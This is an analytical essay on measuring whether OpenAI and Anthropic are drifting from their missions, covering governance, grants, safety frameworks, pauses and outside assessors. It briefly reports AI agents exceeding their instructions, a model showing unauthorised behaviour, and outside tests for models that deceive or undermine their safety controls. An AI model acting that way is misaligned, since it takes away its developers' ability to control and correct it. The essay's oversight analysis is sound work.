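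These sums are large enough to affect anyone's judgement. If a contract with OpenAI made Helion 10% more valuable, Altman's stake would gain about $170 million. Such a gain would not show that OpenAI had overpaid. An early technology investor will probably own part of some firms that OpenAI has good reasons to deal with, and these overlaps are the most likely false alarm.

OpenAI's 2024 tax return is of little help in detecting conflicts of interest. The nonprofit answered "no" when asked whether it had done business with its officers or directors, or with companies in which they held more than 35%. That answer can be true even if important deals go unreported, because the for-profit company signs the large contracts and a billion-dollar stake may be well under 35%. The 2025 agreements require policies on conflicts of interest, but OpenAI has not disclosed the details.

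The most useful evidence in the Health Net case was that the board had turned down much higher offers from other bidders. This suggests looking for similar evidence about an AI company's contracts with companies in which its insiders hold stakes. The stakes alone only identify which contracts to ask about. For each one, an outsider would want to know whether the insider took part in the decision, whether anyone else bid, and who checked the price.

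A share sale should make insider dealings easier to measure. OpenAI is preparing to list, and American securities rules require a listed company to disclose most dealings above $120,000 in which a director or executive has a material interest. The number of disclosed dealings may therefore jump when OpenAI publishes its prospectus, even if its insiders behave no differently.

At Anthropic, the more visible ties are with suppliers. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom supplies the company with computing equipment, offers financing to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of its shares on 20 November. Suppliers that own shares could press Anthropic to keep buying from them, but the shares held by its main business partners, including Amazon and Google, mostly carry no votes. Their influence would come through contracts and credit, so it is more useful to track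 how much Anthropic owes them than how many shares they hold.

### Who can take control away

The OpenAI Foundation controls the company through its Class N shares, which are separate from its 26% ownership stake. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell the whole stake and still choose the board.

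However, the stake protects that power. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months, as Not For Private Gain explained after the restructuring. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the other shareholders' votes would have to favour it (66.7 ÷ 74). They would need 78% if the Foundation's stake fell to 15%, and 67% if it sold everything.

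That percentage is easy to recalculate whenever OpenAI issues shares, and it has probably fallen already. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, and Not For Private Gain estimates that the Foundation's stake would have dropped to 22.3% if all of that was new equity. The required majority among other shareholders would then be about 86%. Even if investors removed a director, only the Foundation could appoint a replacement. Investors could still pressure a director who put the mission first.

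Dilution is a poor sign of intent, because almost every growing company issues shares. An amendment to the Class N rights would be much more serious. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to one, but the public may learn of it only afterwards. Not For Private Gain found no sign of an amendment by September 2026. The next obvious occasion for an amendment will be OpenAI's listing, which its finance chief expects in 2027 or sooner. Unchanged rights are necessary but not enough to protect the mission, since Blue Cross of California kept 98% of WellPoint's votes through a share sale and still lost its separate purpose.

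At Anthropic, the equivalent signal is who can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body that would choose a growing share of directors, eventually a majority. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and the majority needed would rise over time. The post called this power "a kind of failsafe" for investors.

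The October 2026 prospectus shows a different balance. Besides the founders' special share, Anthropic has created a class of shares that lets employees vote on a few limited questions. These presumably include whether to overrule the Trust, which would fit Mowshowitz's conclusion that founders and employees can do so together. Public shareholders have little say. Lichtenberg reports that even a founder who gave away 98% of their ordinary shares would keep a vote on how the special share is used.

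The number of founders who remain in the company that holds the special share is therefore worth watching. All seven belong to it now, and the share would end if five left. That would remove the founders' block of votes and probably leave the Trust stronger, even though founders' departures may look like a loss of commitment to the mission. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone.

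Changes to Anthropic's charter are easier to catch now that it is listed, because listed companies must generally report charter amendments within four business days. Vacancies can also be informative. The Trust had an empty board seat before the listing and an unfilled trustee position in October. Brief vacancies are normal, but a body meant to protect the mission gives up some of its power, without any legal change, if it leaves seats empty for a year.

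### How much the Foundation gives

The Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). This consisted of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year, a payout rate of about 0.02% of the value of its interests in OpenAI.

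Giving has sped up since. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reported on 4 December 2026 that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million. The table compares these sums with the Foundation's assets at the end of the year (2025 for the last three rows).

| | Amount | Share of assets |
|---|---|---|
| Grants in 2024 | $7.6 million | 52% |
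| Grants in 2025 | $41 million | 0.02% |
| Grants approved in eight months of 2026 | $1 billion | 0.6% |
| 5% of assets | $8.35 billion | 5% |

The drop in the payout rate from 52% to 0.02% is a false alarm. Grants rose more than fivefold between those years, and the rate fell only because the assets were valued differently. The 2024 return listed just $14.7 million of assets and did not include anything close to a market value for the nonprofit's interest in OpenAI. A payout rate means little unless the assets are valued the same way each year.

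The 5% minimum payout for private foundations does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which is legally a public charity despite its name. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains why it kept that status after the restructuring. The status also matters for control, because a private foundation and its insiders together generally may not own more than 20% of a company's voting stock.

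Applying the full 5% to 2025 would be unfair, even as a voluntary standard, because the Foundation had held the new stake for only 65 days when the year ended. Prorated for those 65 days, 5% a year comes to about $1.5 billion, and private foundations have until the end of the following year to pay what they owe. The $1 billion approved in 2026 is roughly two-thirds of that amount, though the Foundation has not yet paid all of it. The full $8.35 billion would apply to 2026, and a private foundation would have until the end of 2027 to spend it. If the Foundation is still approving $1 billion a year by then, the gap will be much harder to justify.

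Most of the Foundation's wealth is in shares of an unlisted company, which are difficult to sell. But investors who found $122 billion for OpenAI in March 2026 could presumably have found $8 billion for some of the Foundation's shares. The stronger objection to selling is the loss of control. At the March valuation of $852 billion, selling $8.35 billion of shares a year would reduce the Foundation's stake by about one percentage point annually, and with it some protection against a vote to remove directors. A low payout could therefore mean that the Foundation is guarding its influence, or that directors who sit on both boards would prefer not to put shares on the market.

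The timing of single grants can also distort the rate. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* shows that $40.5 million went to 208 community groups in one round in December 2025. If that round had come a month later, the Foundation would have given almost nothing in 2025. Changes in the share price distort the rate too. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which holds 846.8 million shares, lost about $7 billion of its value on the second day of trading, when the price closed at $88.91. A drop like that would raise the rate of a fund that gave away a fixed sum, making it look more generous.

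Conversion foundations such as Dogwood received cash and had no company to control, so their payout was close to a full measure of their work. The OpenAI Foundation's most important job is oversight, which hardly appears in its accounts. WTOP quotes the accounting professor Brian Mittendorf, who warned that tax forms are poorly suited to capturing whether OpenAI's activities serve its mission. For example, the nonprofit's spending fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, a 94% cut, because the research had moved into the for-profit arm. The drop accurately reflected the move, but OpenAI had announced it long before the return came out.

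The Foundation's rights to further shares deserve more attention than the payout rate. The warrant it received at the restructuring entitles it to additional shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when caution would serve the public better. The Health Net foundation, which held 80% of the company's stock, prompted a similar concern, but the conflict of interest is stronger at OpenAI because the Foundation's committee can also halt the products that drive the price. An outsider could look for this bias by comparing the committee's decisions before and after the price nears the target, though there would be few to compare.

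### The annual mission report

OpenAI's first annual report on its progress towards the mission was due in late October 2026, counting from the restructuring. Not For Private Gain found no such report in early September. Since then, headlines on the OpenAI Foundation's news page have covered grants, data projects and Christiano's appointment, but none mentions the report. OpenAI may still have met the deadline, because the duty to report belongs to the company, which may have published the report elsewhere. It could also argue that "annually" means once per financial year, which would make the first report due in 2027.

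The most likely false alarm is a report that appears a few weeks late. Steward's late accounts were a real warning because Steward was already producing audited figures for its lenders and only had to send a copy. OpenAI is writing a new kind of document, which could explain a short delay but not a report that is still missing by the spring of 2027.

A report's contents matter more than its date. HCA's report on its own record at Mission Health was favourable despite a federal warning. OpenAI could likewise publish a well-written account of its benefits to humanity every year and leave out anything that could count against it.

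Not For Private Gain proposed eight topics for OpenAI's first report, and OpenAI could address several of them with numbers. It could state how many models the Safety and Security Committee reviewed, how many it delayed, and how many people and how much money support the committee. It could name the directors it considers independent. The group also asked whether the Foundation's powers would survive a stock market listing, which OpenAI could answer with a yes or no and the relevant clause.

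Anthropic has made no comparable promise to the public. Its listing now requires it to publish quarterly accounts, but these cover its finances, not its mission. OpenAI's overseers are better placed, because officials in California and Delaware can ask for the committee's figures at their next quarterly meeting with its managers, even if the report has not appeared.

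## Which signals in conduct can be measured at AI companies?

Figures on the committee's reviews would show how often someone stopped a release, but much of what an AI company does for its mission happens before that point. OpenAI's July 2026 security incident arose in internal testing, which suggests that a veto over releases is not enough oversight on its own.

The nearest equivalent to charity care at an AI developer is work that serves the mission and earns nothing. A hospital programme counts as a specific community benefit if the hospital would close it when considering only finances, and this test works fairly well for AI developers too. Research on how to control models that nobody can sell yet counts, because a company considering only finances would probably cut it. Training a chatbot to follow instructions doesn't count, even if the company calls it safety work, because customers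 want it too and the company would keep funding it.

There is almost no public data on how much of this work either company does. Records are better for written policies, pauses and access for outsiders, because each has a date and a text that anyone can compare with what came before.

### Computing power and staff

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team, Superalignment, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years for research on how to control AI much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received anything near the promised share.

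The pledge was also weaker than it sounded, because the 20% applied to a fixed amount. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and sets aside 20 for safety research. If its capacity doubles every year, it will have 1,600 units after four years, and it could keep its promise while the share for safety research fell from 20% to 1.25%. A pledge of 20% of each year's computing power would avoid this. In 2024 the warning came from people who had left the company, and a yearly pledge would still need someone outside to check it.

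In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at a similar figure, about 20%. If that means 20 extra units for every 100 units of monitored work, monitoring takes a sixth of the total computing used. Monitoring also protects OpenAI from lawsuits and lost customers, so a company that cared only about profit would pay for some of it. In that respect, it is more like a hospital's spending on infection control than its charity care.

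The share of computing power that a company reports using for safety would depend heavily on how it defines safety. Suppose it uses 30 of its 1,000 units for research on future risks and 50 for teaching its chatbot to refuse harmful requests. Its safety share is 3% if only the research counts and 8% if both do, so it can report an increase just by changing the definition. Hospitals can similarly reclassify amounts between bad debt and charity care, but they publish both totals.

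Outsiders can estimate staff numbers a little better, because researchers often announce that they are leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term risks of AGI had left. Such counts tend to exaggerate losses, since companies rarely announce each new hire. For example, Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure in July 2026, but by late September Saachi Jain held the post.

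### Safety teams that closed

*OpenAI Report Card* counts four safety teams that OpenAI has dissolved.

| Team | Main work | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI much smarter than people | May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting the mission inside and outside the company | February 2026 |
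| Preparedness | Testing models for severe risks | Mid-2026 |

The campaigners cite a careers website for their list, so it needs checking against first-hand accounts. The first three closures are well documented. Leike complained publicly about how OpenAI had treated his team's work, Miles Brundage announced the end of AGI Readiness when he left, and OpenAI confirmed the third closure after the newsletter Platformer reported it. The evidence for the fourth is weaker. OpenAI still listed a Head of Preparedness among its officers in May 2026, which neither confirms nor rules out a closure a few weeks later.

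A company can close a team and continue its work. OpenAI moved many of these people to other teams, and a safety researcher who works alongside the people training a model may have more influence than one in a separate group. AI companies also reorganise constantly, so the number of closed safety teams means little unless it is compared with the number of closed product teams. A better measure would track whether the researchers stay and their projects continue with a similar budget. If so, the closure was probably administrative. OpenAI's Superalignment team fails that test because both its leaders left and it never received the computing power it was promised.

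### Scoring a policy clause by clause

AI companies publish rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to build or release. They revise these rules often and usually write the summaries of the changes themselves. An outsider can measure the changes better by comparing the old and new versions of each clause on what triggers it, what the company must then do, who decides and which models it covers. A clause scores −1 if it becomes weaker on these points, +1 if it becomes stronger and 0 if it stays the same.

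OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own rules. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's AI safety law, SB 53, and the European Union's code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a "watered-down version" of the older one and lists four differences, shown in the first four rows of the table. The last two rows show clauses that are stronger in the newer document.

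| Clause | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting development | Halt at "Critical" capability until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No explicit halt, though OpenAI may not deploy a model whose risk is unacceptable | −1 |
| Outside testing | OpenAI "will" work with third parties if it thinks a model warrants it and testing is feasible | OpenAI "may" ask for outside input | −1 |
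| Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders | Approves threat models, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and assesses safeguards | Makes recommendations, with no set role in those judgements | −1 |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered if they are a large advance in capability | Covered "in some cases" | −1 |
| Size of harm that counts | Thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion | +1 |
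| Loss of human control | Mostly a subject for further research | A risk category with its own tiers, still exploratory | +1 |

The scores add up to −2 if every clause counts equally. If the halt clause counts three times as much as the others, which seems reasonable, the total is −4. The individual scores are more useful than the total because readers who disagree about the weights can still agree on what changed.

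All four differences the critics identified are real, but two are smaller than they sound. The older promise on outside testing already let OpenAI decide whether testing was warranted, and OpenAI's leaders could always reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations.

A larger problem with the comparison is that the newer document does not replace the older one. OpenAI wrote that it would continue to use and develop the Preparedness Framework, including where its practices go beyond the law. But SB 53 lets California penalise a company that breaks its own published framework, and OpenAI now designates the weaker document as that framework. The stronger promises remain, but a breach of them would be harder to punish. A clause-by-clause score doesn't capture this, so the scorer also has to check who can enforce each document.

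In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California's AI safety law, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without following OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had classed the model as a "High" cybersecurity risk, and the group said this rating required extra safeguards against the model acting against its developers' wishes. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and clarified it in the safety report published with the model.

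The text mostly favours the critics. The phrase about long-range autonomy appears in the column describing the risk, and the column listing safeguards contains no such condition. But those safeguards are for "large-scale internal deployment", and the critics were complaining about a release. The timing of OpenAI's explanation is more telling, because a clarification that would be routine months before a launch looks like an exemption when published on the day. HCA's dispute over trauma care in North Carolina also centred on loose wording, but there both sides had signed the same contract.

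### The halt clause in practice

OpenAI's Astra model, released as GPT-6 Astra, was the first real test of the halt clause. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, although the framework's word was "halt". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and described delaying "parts of" its development and release.

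OpenAI could answer that the duty to halt lasts only until it has specified suitable safeguards, and it named some in August. Not For Private Gain objects that the company was improvising, because the framework contained no standard for Critical models and OpenAI had expected to add one before any model reached that level. OpenAI arguably kept the promise in part. The clause clearly affected its conduct, whereas no one could show that the 2023 computing pledge did.

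A missed review date is easier to score. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year, but by September 2026 the text was 17 months old and did not reflect the restructuring. The company had announced an update in August, after events had forced one.

OpenAI's newer proposals also need to be checked for whether they recommend or require an action. In September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier training run of a certain type continues, and described full safety cases, meaning structured arguments that a system is safe, as aspirational. By 18 November, OpenAI had made a review compulsory before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release (*Managing frontier AI risk*). This change scores +1 and is a sign that a recommendation can become a requirement within two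 months.

### Anthropic's revisions

The same method works on Anthropic's equivalent rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company revised in May 2025 and February 2026.

| Clause | Before | After | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of model weights (the files that make up a trained model) against insiders, May 2025 | Covered theft by more of Anthropic's own staff | Excluded staff with access to the systems that process the weights | −1 |
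| Pausing when safeguards fall short, February 2026 | A commitment to pause, whatever rivals did | A delay only if Anthropic thinks it leads the field and the risk of catastrophe is significant | −1 |
| Public reporting, February 2026 | Reports tied mainly to particular models and thresholds | Regular risk reports and a published list of safety goals | +1 |

The first change was narrow, but Anthropic made it about a week before it first applied that security standard to a model. Changing a rule just before it starts to apply is suspicious for the same reason as OpenAI's late clarification. But a company may also first discover at that point that a rule is impractical, and Anthropic did at least change the text rather than reinterpret it.

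The second change matters far more. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would help nobody if less careful companies kept going. This may be right, and a company that thinks it must be at the frontier to do good could sincerely believe it. But any competitor could make the same argument at any time, and outsiders cannot easily check whether Anthropic believes it is ahead. The new reporting duties make the policy more transparent but do not replace the lost commitment.

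### Pauses and delays

A company that has drifted should be less willing to give up money or time, so a pause that sacrifices either is evidence against drift. The strength of that evidence depends on what the company stopped and why.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Its largest planned training run | Smaller training runs, tests and products | Until 28 August | Stronger safeguards for more capable models |
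| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Products already on sale | 20 September to 1 October | Agents had exceeded their instructions |
| Anthropic, announced November 2026 | Pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment |

OpenAI acknowledged that the August pause was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products" (OpenAI). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the slowdown of Astra might be the first public case of a leading lab holding back a model over cybersecurity concerns. But GPT-6 Astra was on sale by 11 September, at most five weeks after the slowdown became public.

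The slowdown also came at a convenient time for OpenAI. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that demand for Astra had left the company so short of computing power that it stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan. Pausing a training run can free chips for paying customers. Nobody outside the company knows whether OpenAI used them that way, but a regulator could ask how it used the chips during each pause.

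OpenAI's decision on 28 September to delay another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is probably better evidence. The company's own researchers had raised the concerns that led to the delay, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Jain said the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which customers pay for, but "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour. A company gives up more by holding back a nearly finished product than by postponing an experiment. However, the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when any company would want to look responsible.

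No incident prompted Anthropic's delay, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who announced it on 30 November in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company had been listed for only 11 days, and the delay risked disappointing its new shareholders. Its revised policy no longer required a pause of this kind, so Anthropic did more than it had promised, but it can also end the delay at any time without breaking a promise.

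A pause is stronger evidence against drift when no public embarrassment prompted it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company has drifted. After a public embarrassment, perhaps 60% of sound companies would pause, and so would 40% of drifting ones, because they are under pressure. Seeing a pause then lowers the chance of drift only to 14%. If nothing has gone wrong, perhaps 20% of sound companies and only 5% of drifting ones would pause, so seeing a pause lowers the chance to 6%. These percentages are guesses, but an unprompted pause would lower the chance further than a prompted one for most plausible values.

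Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December 2026 that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of its length. That is plausible if research continues during the delay and the company can catch up afterwards. The exact number deserves little trust because it comes from a model of how AI progress works. Still, it is a reason not to measure restraint in weeks of paused training, since even a sincere pause that sets the company back can do very little for the public.

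The pauses are some evidence against the strongest form of Lévesque's claim that AI companies put profit first, since nobody has shown that the market demanded them. They are consistent with a milder version, in which companies accept delays short enough that they don't fall behind competitors.

### Letting outsiders in

In November 2026 OpenAI admitted staff from four organisations as "embedded assessors": Apollo Research and METR, which test models for dangerous behaviour, Transluce, which builds tools for understanding AI systems, and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside them (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Whether this was progress depends on what it is compared with.

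| | November 2025 | Altman's promise, September 2026 | Terms in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Mainly early versions of models, with deeper access when needed | "Employee-like access" to internal systems | Some internal models and training processes, with a set scope for each assessor |
| Talking to staff | Not part of the published terms | As an employee would | Freely only with pre-approved staff, for the assessors allowed to do so |
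| Publishing | After OpenAI's review and written approval, with contract terms confidential | Not specified | Apollo may explain the conditions and limits of its work |

The new terms are clearly better than those of 2025. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) made the agreement's own terms confidential, so a tester could not freely tell the public what it had been unable to see. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to disclose this as essential. Apollo is sending six people for four months (two person-years) to look for models that try to undermine their own safety controls or those of their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project, with six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.

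The terms fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

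Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and calls the partners credible, but points out that OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's pledge. Omitting an earlier promise is a small warning sign that anyone can detect by comparing the two texts. Still, OpenAI did more than its written framework required. The May framework said it "may" seek outside input, and six months later it had outsiders in the building, so a score based only on the text would have indicated the wrong direction.

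The restrictions on interviews matter most for detecting drift because an employee can tell an assessor which tests nobody ran. A monitor who sees only the files the company selects has the same problem as Mission Health's monitor in North Carolina. A regulator could track the share of relevant staff whom assessors may approach freely and the number of passages OpenAI asks assessors to remove or delay.

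Whether OpenAI renews its assessors' contracts will also be informative. If both pilots began in November, Transluce's ends around the turn of the year and Apollo's in spring 2027. OpenAI chooses its assessors, so it could decline to invite back one that had embarrassed it. If an assessor published something unwelcome and then got a longer contract, that would be good evidence of openness.

Anthropic pledged employee-level access before OpenAI did. In November, an outside report found that AI was significantly speeding up Anthropic's model development, and NPR reported that this had raised concern among researchers. A company that lets assessors publish such findings has given up some control over its public image. But the finding also suggests that Anthropic's models are very capable, which does little harm to a company with newly listed shares.

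### Scorecards

Several groups combine signals like these into a grade. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. A panel of outside experts grades each company. OpenAI's grade rose from D+ in December 2024 to C+ in December 2025, and Anthropic's rose from C to C+. By this measure, OpenAI improved during the year in which it restructured and dropped "safely" from its mission statement.

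This reading may be correct, but such an index compares a company's current practice with an ideal or with other companies, whereas drift is movement away from the company's own purpose. A company can also raise its grade by publishing documents about what it already does. A grade given in December 2025 could not reflect the events of the following summer, so an annual index provides late warning in a field that changes this fast.

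Item-by-item scoring is easier to check. *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford University's research centre CRFM, sets each score next to the disclosure behind it. OpenAI got 0 for disclosing how it acquires training data because the scorers found its published paragraph on the subject, which mentioned public information and partners, too general. A reader who disagrees can change that one score and see what difference it makes. *OpenAI Report Card*, by contrast, is more useful as a list of things to check than as a measurement, because campaigners who had opposed the restructuring wrote both the questions and the grades.

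### Lobbying and stated policy

A company might publish one position on regulation and pay lobbyists to argue for another. OpenAI's stated policy on regulation is fairly strong. Its June 2026 agenda lists the safety, security and accountability of frontier models among its priorities (OpenAI). In October it called for common transparency rules, government testing of models before release and support for independent assessors (OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*). *OpenAI Report Card*, which is critical of the company, records that OpenAI also urged California's governor to add shutdown controls and independent audits to SB 53.

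The positions a company takes when lobbying are much harder to find. Federal lobbying reports list the bills a company lobbied on and its quarterly spending, but not which side it took. Open letters are better evidence because they commit the company to a position on a particular text. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to have safety plans and a way to shut the models down. It argued that such rules should come from Congress. By 2026 it was asking California for shutdown controls, so on this issue its position has moved towards its mission. Anthropic gave the amended SB 1047 cautious support and endorsed SB 53 before it became law.

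OpenAI's October paper uses the word "harmonized", which could mean common rules that raise every state to a high standard or common rules that replace the strictest state laws with something weaker. OpenAI's response to a federal bill that lets states set stricter rules would show which it means. OpenAI could oppose such a bill in good faith, since complying with 50 sets of rules is expensive, but its opposition would be hard to reconcile with asking California for tougher rules.

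### Which measures are most useful

The ranking below uses the tests for a good indicator, except the one that requires a comparison group. Every measure fails that test because there are so few similar companies.

| Rank | Measure | Warning time | Can outsiders check it? | Main way it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Policy clauses | Good, since a rule often changes before conduct does | Yes, from the published texts | Conduct may be better or worse than the text |
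| 2 | Terms for outside assessors | Good | Partly, if assessors may describe their limits | The company chooses the assessors |
| 3 | Pauses and delays | Moderate | Dates yes, costs no | Pressure or a chip shortage may explain them |
| 4 | Closed teams and departures | Moderate | Partly, through people who leave | The work may continue elsewhere |
| 5 | Lobbying against stated policy | Moderate | Letters yes, private meetings no | Spending reports don't show which side a company took |
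| 6 | Scorecards | Poor | Yes, if each item has its own score | Better disclosure can look like better conduct |
| 7 | Safety's share of computing power | Potentially good | No | The company can relabel other work as safety |

Policy clauses come first mainly because a company cannot quietly alter a text that others have saved. But conduct can change before the rules do, as Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's assessors both illustrate, so policy clauses work best alongside the second and third measures. A weaker clause followed by shorter pauses and narrower access would be much more worrying than any of these changes alone.

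The share of computing power spent on safety research is the measure closest to charity care. It comes last only because nobody outside the company can check it, and this could change quickly. Companies already record which jobs run on which chips, since they have to ration chips. An embedded assessor could agree a definition of safety research with the company, sample a few hundred jobs at random and publish the percentage each quarter. Outsiders would learn little from the first figure, but it would give them the baseline they lacked when OpenAI made its 2023 pledge.
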